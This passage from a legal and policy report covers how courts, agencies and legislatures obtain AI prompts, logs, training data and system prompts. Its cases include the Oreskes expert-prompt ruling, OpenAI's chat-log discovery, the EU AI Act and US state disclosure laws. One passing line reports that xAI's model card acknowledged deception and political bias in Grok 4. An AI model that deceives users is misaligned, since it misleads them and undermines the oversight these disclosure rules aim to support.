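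Oreskes's assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, ran the companies' documents through OpenAI's GPT-4o on a Microsoft cloud service. According to CLF, the model returned lists of document numbers, and Oreskes then read the documents herself. She testified that she used "AI as a sieve" and that AI generated nothing in her report.

According to the Climate Litigation Database, Shell's lawyers asked the court in December 2025 to make the Conservation Law Foundation produce the prompts behind the sieve or, failing that, to penalise it for not preserving evidence. The database lists the case under its earlier name, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co*.

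Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell on 18 May 2026 in a short docket entry (No. 970). Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first federal decision of its kind. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026) quotes most of the reasoning, in which the judge answers three objections from CLF.

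CLF's first objection was that prompts fall outside the scope of discovery. Farrish replied that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery" and that narrowing thousands of possible sources to a working set was part of Oreskes's method.

CLF then relied on the parties' agreement not to seek each other's expert notes, drafts and communications, arguing that prompts were notes. Farrish held that an agreement has to be "quite clear" before it can block relevant evidence, and this one, made by email in August 2024, did not mention AI. One reader of eDiscovery Today objected that the parties had obviously meant to keep the whole process of writing a report private, whatever tools the expert used. That is a fair reading of what they intended, but it would also have let either side hide how its expert chose the evidence, which is a lot to infer from the word "notes".

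Finally, CLF said it had nothing left to produce, because Oreskes had used only "search terms" and it had already handed those over. Courts usually accept such a statement, but Farrish did not, because Kaurov had referred to prompts in a sworn declaration. Farrish ordered CLF to revise its answers and, if a diligent search found nothing more, to say so in a signed response. The court could then impose sanctions if the response was untrue.

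CLF asked the district judge, Vernon Oliver, to overturn the order, and he suspended it on 3 June. Clark (2026), in *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*, that week described the case as a test of how courts would handle AI in expert evidence. One of CLF's new arguments was that Shell had asked for the prompts by email and had never served a formal request. ACEDS thought this argument was the most likely to succeed, but it failed along with the rest. CLF had sent signed responses to the emails in September 2025 without objecting to how the requests were made.

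Oliver affirmed the order in full on 20 November 2026, in docket entry 1032, and gave CLF until 18 December to comply. He added a second legal ground, which Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) treats as independent of the first. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(a)(2)(B)(i) requires an expert's report to state the expert's opinions and "the basis" for them. Oliver held that prompts used to decide which documents an expert reads are part of that basis.

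The second ground could have the greater effect. The opposing side has to know enough to ask for prompts that are only part of the method, but prompts that are part of the basis belong in the report from the start. A judge may exclude evidence that a party wrongly left out of a report, so a lawyer who hires an expert now has a strong reason to find out early whether anyone on the team is using AI.

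CLF's side has some merit. Historians have always relied on research assistants to find documents, and nobody expects an assistant to write down every thought about which box to open. However, an assistant can be questioned about those choices at a deposition, whereas the model cannot explain afterwards why it passed over a document. According to ACEDS, courts have also treated lists of search terms and the protocols for computer-assisted document review as open to discovery since 2012. Requiring disclosure of prompts modestly extends that practice.

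The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) notes that the May order did not address lawyers' own prompts or whether Oreskes's evidence is admissible. Other federal judges do not have to follow a district court's decision. Both orders are directed at CLF, so they don't require OpenAI or Microsoft to disclose anything about how they set up the model.

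### Search terms, prompts and the missing log

The argument over "search terms" affects what Shell can learn. A conventional search engine looks for words, but a language model receives an instruction, and the search term is only part of it. If Kaurov wanted documents on sea-level rise, an instruction to list every document that mentions "sea-level rise" could miss a memo about storm surges reaching the fuel tanks. An instruction to list every document about flood risk would probably include it. Someone who has only the search term can't tell which instruction the model received.

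That instruction may no longer exist. According to ACEDS, CLF's account of its records has changed. In August 2025, CLF told Shell that no experimental prompts were stored. In December, Kaurov declared that he had used prompts and outputs interactively and had not preserved a complete log. By June 2026, CLF's position was that no log existed in any form. These statements may be consistent, but their differences help explain why Farrish wanted a signature.

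Oreskes could discard irrelevant documents that the model selected, but she could not notice relevant ones that it missed. Shell's lawyers can look for important documents that her report ignores, because the documents came from their own clients. Without the log, though, they can't tell whether the model missed a document or Oreskes read it and thought it unimportant, and only the second would be a good subject for cross-examination.

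The prompts and outputs may be on Microsoft's systems as well as Kaurov's computer. ACEDS notes that Microsoft's service can keep such records temporarily to monitor abuse, and argues that CLF must at least ask the company whether it has any. Any temporary copy has probably been deleted, more than a year after the work.

### What an expert's prompts can reveal

An expert witness's ChatGPT prompts survived in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. Koebler (2026) reports in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* that the expert used ChatGPT to write a report defending the manufacturer 3M. The title apparently quotes one of the prompts. Such a request suggests that the expert started from the conclusion, which readers would be unlikely to learn from a finished report.

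In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a family trust dispute in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, an expert named Charles Ranson had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of the damages. The judge did not have the prompts, and Ranson could not remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked.

Judge Jonathan Schopf's court tested Copilot by asking it on three computers what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. It answered $949,070.97, then $948,209.63, then a little over $951,000. The answers differ by only about 0.3 per cent, which would hardly matter in a damages award, but a calculator would have given the same figure each time. Schopf rejected the expert's damages figures, for other reasons as well, and held that lawyers in his court must disclose AI-generated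 evidence before they offer it. The judge may then hold a hearing on whether the evidence is reliable enough to admit.

Schopf could run that test only because the sum was simple enough to reconstruct. He still didn't know whether his question resembled Ranson's. If lawyers must disclose their use of AI, the other side knows to ask about it, but still has nothing to examine if the expert kept no record.

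### Software used by insurers and employers

In lawsuits over vendors' systems, the plaintiffs did not type the prompts and usually never saw the software. Many of these systems are scoring models rather than chatbots, so they have no system prompt. The nearest equivalents are the training data, the weights and the settings each customer chose.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in 2023, families of elderly patients are suing the health insurer over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that it pressed staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. The company says the tool only helps to plan care and does not decide coverage.

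The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but kept those based on the insurance contract, under which clinical staff were supposed to make the decisions. In September 2025 a magistrate judge refused UnitedHealth's request to split discovery into stages, which would have delayed the families' access to much of the evidence.

To prove the remaining claims, the families have to show that software took over a decision that the contract gave to people. That could have broken the contract even if the model was perfectly accurate. Records of how often staff departed from the predicted date, and what happened to those who did, would therefore be much better evidence than the model's weights.

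In July 2025, Judge Rita Lin, of a federal court in California, ordered Workday to list the customers that had turned on AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. The order came in a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's software to sort applications, and that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities. In May, Lin had let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday then tried to exclude HiredScore's tools from the case, arguing that they were a separate product, but Lin included them.

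The plaintiffs learned from this where the software was in use, which they needed to know to find other people it might have harmed, but they learned very little about how it scored anyone. A rejected applicant normally can't know which of an employer's many products led to the rejection, so plaintiffs may need a customer list like this one before they can make a useful request for a model or its settings.

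In January 2026, two job applicants in California sued Eightfold, another company whose software rates candidates for employers, on different legal grounds. They argue that Eightfold's ratings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that gives people the right to check their credit files. If they are right, applicants should receive notice of the reports, see what they contain and be able to correct mistakes, without first proving discrimination. Eightfold denies the applicants' allegation that it gathers information from social media, and says it works with data that candidates and employers provide.

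The theory is promising for someone whose file contains a wrong fact, but it would do less for someone who wants to know how the score was calculated. The Act's general right to see one's file does not cover "risk scores or predictors", and Eightfold could argue that a rating of how well a candidate fits a job is a predictor. An applicant might then receive the employment history that went into the rating but not the rating itself.

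### Training data and chat logs in the copyright cases

Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have obtained much deeper access than any job applicant has. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed on terms for inspecting its training data. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data in a secure room at OpenAI's offices, on a computer without an internet connection. They had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave recording devices outside, but could take notes.

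These terms resemble those Cybergenetics offered in *Pickett*, but they suit the task better. Pickett's expert needed to run the program, whereas an expert looking for a novel in training text can search for a few distinctive sentences and write down the result.

Parties who inspect training data on the other side's computers can lose their work. OpenAI gave *The New York Times* and other publishers virtual machines (simulated computers) for searching its training data. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their search results. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original folder structure and file names, so the publishers had to redo much of their work. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the publishers had requested.

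The publishers also wanted to know what ChatGPT had told its users, and on 2 December 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to begin producing 20 million chat logs, which include users' prompts and the model's answers. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* records OpenAI's objections that the logs were generally irrelevant and that producing them was disproportionate to the needs of the case. OpenAI had said that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were unrelated to the dispute, and it proposed to search for the relevant ones itself. The order required OpenAI to remove identifying details before producing the logs, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in January 2026.

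If OpenAI's figure is correct, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations are relevant. But the publishers also needed the irrelevant ones, because they could not show how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles without knowing how often it doesn't. A search that the defendant designs also has the same problem as Kaurov's sieve, since nobody else can see what it missed.

The privacy risk falls on users who are not involved in the lawsuit. Someone who described an illness to ChatGPT may remain recognisable after the company removes names and addresses. A sample exposes fewer conversations than the full archive, and a protective order limits who can read them, but neither eliminates the risk.

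### The chatbot-injury cases

Vendors' instructions to a chatbot matter most in lawsuits by people who say it harmed them or a relative. *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. To find out why the model answered as it did, they would need the system prompt, filters and model version in use during each conversation, which the users' own chat histories don't contain.

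Published rules can partly substitute for internal documents. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in 2025, allege in their suit that OpenAI weakened its instructions on conversations about self-harm. They based this allegation partly on successive versions of OpenAI's published rules, and so could make it before obtaining any internal documents. They still have to connect a general rule to the answers their son received.

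### Why a right to inspect needs a duty to retain

A court can order people to search for records and hand over what they have, but not to recreate a prompt that nobody saved. American law requires parties to preserve relevant evidence, but generally only once they expect a lawsuit. If someone then carelessly loses electronic records, a federal judge can take steps to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable, require proof that the person meant to deprive the other side of them.

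These rules suit *Equilon* fairly well, because Kaurov was working on a lawsuit already under way and somebody could have told him to save everything. But they work badly for routine decisions. The hypothetical benefits office makes thousands of decisions without expecting to be sued over any of them. If its software deletes each log after a week, the log may be gone before an applicant reads the refusal letter, and the office has probably broken no duty to the court.

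A product's design can create this problem. Draft One, sold by the police-equipment company Axon, uses AI to turn body-camera audio into a draft police report, which the officer edits and signs. Axon designed it not to keep the original draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that a company manager had explained that storing drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors.

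Suppose a final report says that a suspect reached for a waistband. The sentence is the officer's recollection if the officer added it, but if the model did, it may be a transcription error or a fabrication that the officer missed. The final report looks the same either way. A defence lawyer can ask the officer at trial, perhaps a year later, but the first draft would quickly show who added the sentence.

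California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies that use AI to write reports to keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report. Each report must include a disclosure that AI helped write it, and the officer must sign to confirm its accuracy. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. With the draft and the recording, a defence lawyer can see what the AI added and what the officer changed.

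The law's list does not include the vendor's system prompt. The omission matters little in a dispute over one sentence, because the recording shows whether the sentence is accurate. It would matter more to a claim that the software describes suspects in a slanted way in thousands of reports, because the cause might be an instruction that only the vendor has.

Federal prosecutors have also begun to ask about retention. In a memorandum of 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told them to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed an AI system to do and what it did. Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memorandum singles out zero data retention, in which a provider does not store prompts and outputs. Companies may have to justify it. The memorandum creates no new legal duty,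 but a company under investigation has good reason to satisfy the prosecutors who decide whether to charge it.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and their deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. *When the agent becomes a witness* (Robinson, 2026) explains that lawmakers have postponed those duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The six-month minimum may also be too short. CLF's opponents first asked about prompts within a few months of the work, but the court did not finally order disclosure for more than a year.

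Privacy is the serious objection to keeping logs, because a log that could help an applicant also contains bank statements that a thief could steal or another agency could demand. Storage cost is a weak reason not to keep them. If the benefits office handles 10,000 applications a year and the full text of each takes up 50 kilobytes, a year of logs comes to 500 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

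In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. The order covered a huge number of people's private conversations to protect evidence about newspaper articles. OpenAI's duty to keep collecting new logs ended that September. A retention rule for decisions about benefits, jobs or criminal charges can be much narrower, because it only has to cover cases in which someone may have a right to object, and it can expire when that right does.

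### Proposed Rule 707

Records and access also matter to a proposed change in the federal rules of evidence. Under Rule 702, the written rule behind the *Daubert* test, an expert's opinion broadly has to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. A party might try to avoid these requirements by offering a program's output without an expert to present it.

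Rule 707 would close that gap. The draft reproduced in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* applies when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and the evidence would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The judge must then find that the evidence meets the same four requirements. The draft exempts the output of basic scientific instruments. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports that the rule's drafters gave the example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed a disease.

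In May 2025, the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists the comment period as August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and planned a small conference that autumn to gather more views. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then at least three years from taking effect.

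The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Other critics worried that it would encourage parties to do without human experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If she is right, the rule would add a check that may not exist now.

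The wording is a more practical difficulty. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), a conservative legal group, objected in its comment that an ordinary computer printout is literally "machine-generated". Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead, which would exclude records that only store what a person typed. That is clearly better, but judges would still have to decide whether a document search like Kaurov's produces a conclusion.

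The rule's text gives the opposing side no right to inspect the program, its training data or its prompts. A judge could refuse to admit output that nobody outside the company has been able to test, which would put some pressure on vendors to allow testing. But the rule uses the standard applied in *Anderson*, where the court found the evidence reliable enough to admit although the defence had never seen the code. Roth has argued since her 2017 article *Machine Testimony* that opposing parties should be able to examine and test such programs before trial, which would require a separate rule.

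Oliver's second ground in *Equilon* would not help either, because the duty to disclose the basis of an opinion applies to the written reports of expert witnesses, and Rule 707 covers cases with no such witness. An opponent could still request the prompts through ordinary discovery, but would need to know to ask for them, and someone would need to have kept them.

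## What do laws and public contracts require to be disclosed?

A court order applies to one dispute and usually comes long after the decision that caused it. Legislatures and public buyers can require disclosure in advance, and in the United States and the European Union they now do so for many AI systems. Under these rules, the details go mostly to buyers and regulators, while the public gets summaries and a person affected by a decision gets at most an explanation. None of the main rules requires a company to publish a deployed product's system prompt, and several let the company make the first decision about what is secret.

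### The minimum that American agencies must request

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor can show neutrality by disclosing the model's system prompt, but Neumann and colleagues point out that it can disclose specifications, evaluations or other documents instead.

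The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, turned the order into instructions that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also called M-26-04, requires agencies to request four things from anyone who wants to sell them a language model:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, risks and test scores;
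- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the order's principles.

A vendor that already publishes a model card can probably meet this minimum without revealing anything new. These cards do not usually include the system prompt.

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. OMB's optional list includes system-level prompts, particularly instructions for handling incomplete or contradictory information. It also includes the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask which prompts, filters or fine-tuning the vendor added. OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

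The advice on weights is sensible, but it is harder to see why the prompt should be optional, since it is easy to hand over and officials can read it. OMB also says that optional requests should concern truthfulness or neutrality. Suppose a contractor had written the invented benefits office's prompt. The line that wrongly counts every deposit as income isn't partisan and has little to do with how the model answers factual questions. An agency could comply fully with the memorandum without ever seeing that line.

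OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### What have agencies obtained?

Little is publicly known about what vendors have handed over. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reported that the public knew little more than the names of the language models in federal use. The main government website did not list which models or versions xAI and OpenAI were supplying. The government had said that the models on its shared platform, USAI.gov, had no guardrails beyond the providers' own.

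Hickok mainly objects that OMB never specified how detailed a card has to be. xAI first released Grok 4 without one. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged deception and political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what it had done about them, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". An agency could accept either card and still meet OMB's minimum.

Hickok's claim that existing contracts got "a free pass" is somewhat too strong, because agencies are supposed to amend them where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. But xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so without an amendment it could supply Grok on the old terms until about March 2027. xAI charges $0.42 per agency, so making disclosure a condition of payment is not much of a threat, although losing the government as a customer would be.

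Agencies will probably not release the information they obtain. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a company claiming this exemption does not have to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. The information qualifies as confidential at least when the company keeps it private and the government has promised privacy. A judge can review an agency's refusal only if the requester sues.

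### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, so its standard terms apply to much of the federal market. It published drafts of an AI clause in March and June 2026 and released the final wording in the autumn.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required the most disclosure. Contractors would have had to provide, on request and under a promise of confidentiality, existing documents on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". The system would have had to summarise the steps between an input and an output and link to its sources. Before replacing a model, a contractor would also have had to make a reasonable effort to give the agency 30 days with the old and new versions side by side, or 15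 days for a minor update, during which the agency could have run the same cases through both.

The June draft added a provision that explicitly exempted proprietary source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A contractor that regards its prompt as a trade secret could have relied on this provision to withhold it.

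Contractors objected that they did not have some of the information a proposed General Services Administration (GSA) clause would have required. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explains that most contractors use or adapt someone else's model. The clause would have made them certify whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws, which providers do not usually tell their customers. The Coalition wanted contractors to be protected from liability whenever a provider refused to cooperate.

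This is a real difficulty, and OMB acknowledges it. But under the Coalition's solution, the government would know least about the products with the most layers of instructions, even though there is more to find out about them. A contractor that cannot get basic facts about a model from its provider can choose another model, and a large buyer that insists on those facts gives providers a reason to supply them.

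GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that contractors must provide documentation where compliance depends on the model's configuration, and that the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms.

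The right to test is more useful than another card, but the duty to report changes is weak. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias, loosens safeguards or makes the model less accurate. A contractor that rewrites a prompt without testing the result may not know that the change had one of these effects and must be reported.

Both drafts treated system prompts submitted by or on behalf of the government as government data, which the government owns. This ownership rule may be as useful as the disclosure terms, since a contractor would find it hard to withhold prompts from the agency that owns them. The rule would not cover a prompt the contractor wrote earlier and reuses for many customers. The final clause also protects material a contractor develops independently of the contract.

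### What the EU's AI Act gives to whom

The EU's AI Act requires different parts of the same information to be disclosed to different people. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include software that helps decide on public benefits, credit or jobs, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed those rules.

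| Recipient | What they receive | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model | August 2025 |
| Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Its capabilities, its limitations and what they need to integrate it | August 2025 |
| Deployers of a high-risk system | Instructions on its accuracy, known risks and human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products |
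| Regulators of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, training and test data, and sometimes source code | December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products |
| People affected by a high-risk system | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Probably December 2027 |

The technical documentation for a high-risk system must cover its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them. The Act does not mention system prompts here, but a provider could hardly describe how the benefits assistant works without including the rule on deposits. If the office had turned a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for sorting applications, it would count as the provider under the Act. It would then have to write the documentation itself, and somebody might notice the mistake while writing it.

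Regulators can see the documentation and the data without justifying each request. To get source code, they must give reasons, show that they need it to check whether the system complies, and have found tests and audits based on the other material insufficient. The Act therefore takes a middle position on the question that divided American judges in the DNA cases. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

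Article 78 requires regulators to request only what is strictly necessary and to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive, but it does not let a company refuse their requests. The Act's secrecy rules mainly restrict where material can go after a regulator has seen it, which is much better than letting the holder decide. The drawback for an applicant is that a regulator who found the line about deposits could make the office correct it but normally could not give the applicant the file.

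The applicant would have to rely on Article 86, the right to an explanation from the deployer, because the right that the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers only decisions that are solely automated in law or in effect. Article 86 also covers decisions that an official bases on a system's output, such as the caseworker's refusal. It has no exception of its own for trade secrets, although other EU or national laws can restrict it. It is unclear when the right will start to apply to such decisions. The original date was August 2026, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them for benefits, credit and jobs now start in December 2027.

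### The Code of Practice and the system prompt

The EU addresses system prompts most clearly in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that follows this chapter writes a "model specification", which sets out the principles the model should follow, how to rank them, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. The model's evaluators receive this specification, but the public does not.

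Neumann and colleagues criticise the Code for covering only part of the prompt stack. The Code does not cover instructions that deployers add, and it does not require companies to record prompt versions or have the model re-evaluated after they edit the prompt. An evaluator who received Grok's prompt on 1 July 2025 would have had an outdated version within a week.

Some governments set stricter expectations for their own use of AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency said it would track changes to models, prompts and data in a trial of language models that evaluate procurement applications, so that it could reproduce the results. Under British guidance from December 2025, public bodies should document their system prompts and make sure operators understand how the system works in different situations.

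### Evidence in European injury claims

A new EU directive on product liability lets an injured person who makes a plausible case ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can restrict who sees any trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

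If an app recommends far too much insulin and a patient ends up in hospital, the patient has the recommendation and the medical records but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the model or a setting. A manufacturer that refused to disclose these details would begin the case with a presumption against it. Prosecutors in Ohio similarly could not use Cybercheck evidence because of secrecy.

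The directive requires a manufacturer to disclose only evidence it has, so a company that deleted the log has no log to disclose. A judge can still presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or personal data files, so a person who lost a benefit or a job because of faulty software cannot use it.

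### American state laws

Most of the new state laws concern either the largest AI models or training data. Colorado's law is the main one aimed at the use of AI in ordinary decisions. It passed in 2026, replacing a broader 2024 law, and is due to take effect in January 2027, as is New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | What companies disclose | To whom | What they may withhold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
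| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The public | Trade secrets and material sensitive for security or public safety | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue |
| California's AB 2013 | High-level summary of training datasets | The public | No exception for trade secrets | No dedicated reviewer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework; serious incidents | The public; the state | Much the same as SB 53 | The attorney general |
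| Colorado's 2026 law | Documentation; reasons for an adverse decision | Deployers; affected people | Trade secrets | The attorney general |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. If a developer of such a model redacts part of a published document, it must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years. Nobody is required to review that text, so the developer's judgement about what to redact stands unless the state investigates.

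New York announced in November 2026 that a unit under its attorney general would lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring. The unit's staff could examine redactions, though they have many other tasks.

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) identified the weakness in such laws while four of them were still bills. Suppose a developer invents an efficient safety test that competitors could copy once they knew the basic idea. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply fully, but readers could not judge whether the test was any good. Trade secrets are defined so broadly that a company could also redact merely embarrassing material and argue that it qualifies.

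AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data. The description must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted works, personal information or artificially generated data. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to systems released since January 2022.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, shortly before that date. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, finding that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. Pathway had raised the same objection to OpenEvidence's claim about its prompt.

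### Does forced disclosure take property?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Publishing a trade secret permanently ends it, so a law that requires a company to publish one may count as taking its property.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency publish some of it. The US Supreme Court held that Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, so publishing that data would be a taking. Monsanto had no such expectation for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules, because it then knew the agency could publish it. The Court left the law standing because Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal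 government, although Hattingh writes that the Court struck down part of it.

Lower courts have sometimes found such an expectation of secrecy without any promise. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients if doing so might reduce health risks. The judges held that Philip Morris could expect secrecy because laws had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

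These cases give xAI a better argument about old data than about new data. AB 2013 became law in September 2024 but also applies to earlier models, so a company may have collected data for them without expecting to have to describe it. However, California had never promised to keep that data secret. A developer that has assembled a dataset since 2024 is in the same position as Monsanto after the law changed. A high-level summary also reveals much less than a recipe, and a court might decide that requiring one takes nothing of value.

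A broader weakness of the argument is that governments have long required companies to print ingredients and warnings on their products. A state can present disclosure as a condition of receiving a benefit, such as a licence or protection from lawsuits. It is more disputed whether permission to sell at all counts as such a benefit. If it always did, a state could demand any secret from any company that wanted to sell there.

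Hattingh worries more about future laws than current ones. If states always let companies redact trade secrets, AI developers will come to expect it, and a court may later treat that expectation as a reason to rule against a stricter law. Hattingh therefore proposes adding a public-interest exception now. Companies could not redact a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks from a model or how the developer manages them. They could still redact it for another valid reason, such as national security.

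A second proposal would require the developer to send its redactions and the reasons for them to the attorney general for review. The attorney general could challenge them after hearing from the developer and considering other ways to disclose the same facts. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge a company's claim of secrecy and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

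The exception has its own problems. Nobody can take back a secret published by mistake, and "reasonably informed" is vague enough for a company and a state to disagree about it in good faith. Hattingh accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what goes into a safety framework, so a cautious company might respond by leaving out the most revealing details. Giving the full text only to a regulator would avoid most of these problems, but it would leave the public dependent on the regulator's judgement.

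The review seems more useful than the exception. Companies that apply the exception to themselves will rarely catch the redactions that matter most, but an official who reads the full text can at least object to a claim that is plainly too broad. Hattingh considers the exception more important, because it would set expectations even if nobody enforced it. Neither proposal would help the benefits applicant, since a miscounted loan is not a catastrophic risk.

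### Source code in criminal cases and trade agreements

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill in the US Congress, would settle much of the dispute between the judges in *Chubbs* and *Pickett*, though only for federal cases. Representative Mark Takano of California introduced versions of it in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but Congress passed none of them. The bill would stop anyone from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence from a criminal defendant who would otherwise be entitled to it. The defence would get the source code and a working copy of the program without having to show a particular need for them.

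The bill would also give the defence earlier versions of the program, which defendants lacked when New York's DNA laboratory changed its software without telling anyone. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set standards for forensic software and run a testing programme. But states bring most American prosecutions, and their courts could keep their own rules on trade secrets.

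Some trade agreements limit governments' power to demand source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids each country to require access to the source code of another member's software, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. Supporters want to stop governments from making foreign companies hand over code that could then reach local competitors. Critics fear that such clauses will block inspections meant to find faults before they hurt anyone. The US government came to share some of this concern, and in October 2023 it withdrew its support for a similar clause in talks at the World Trade Organization.

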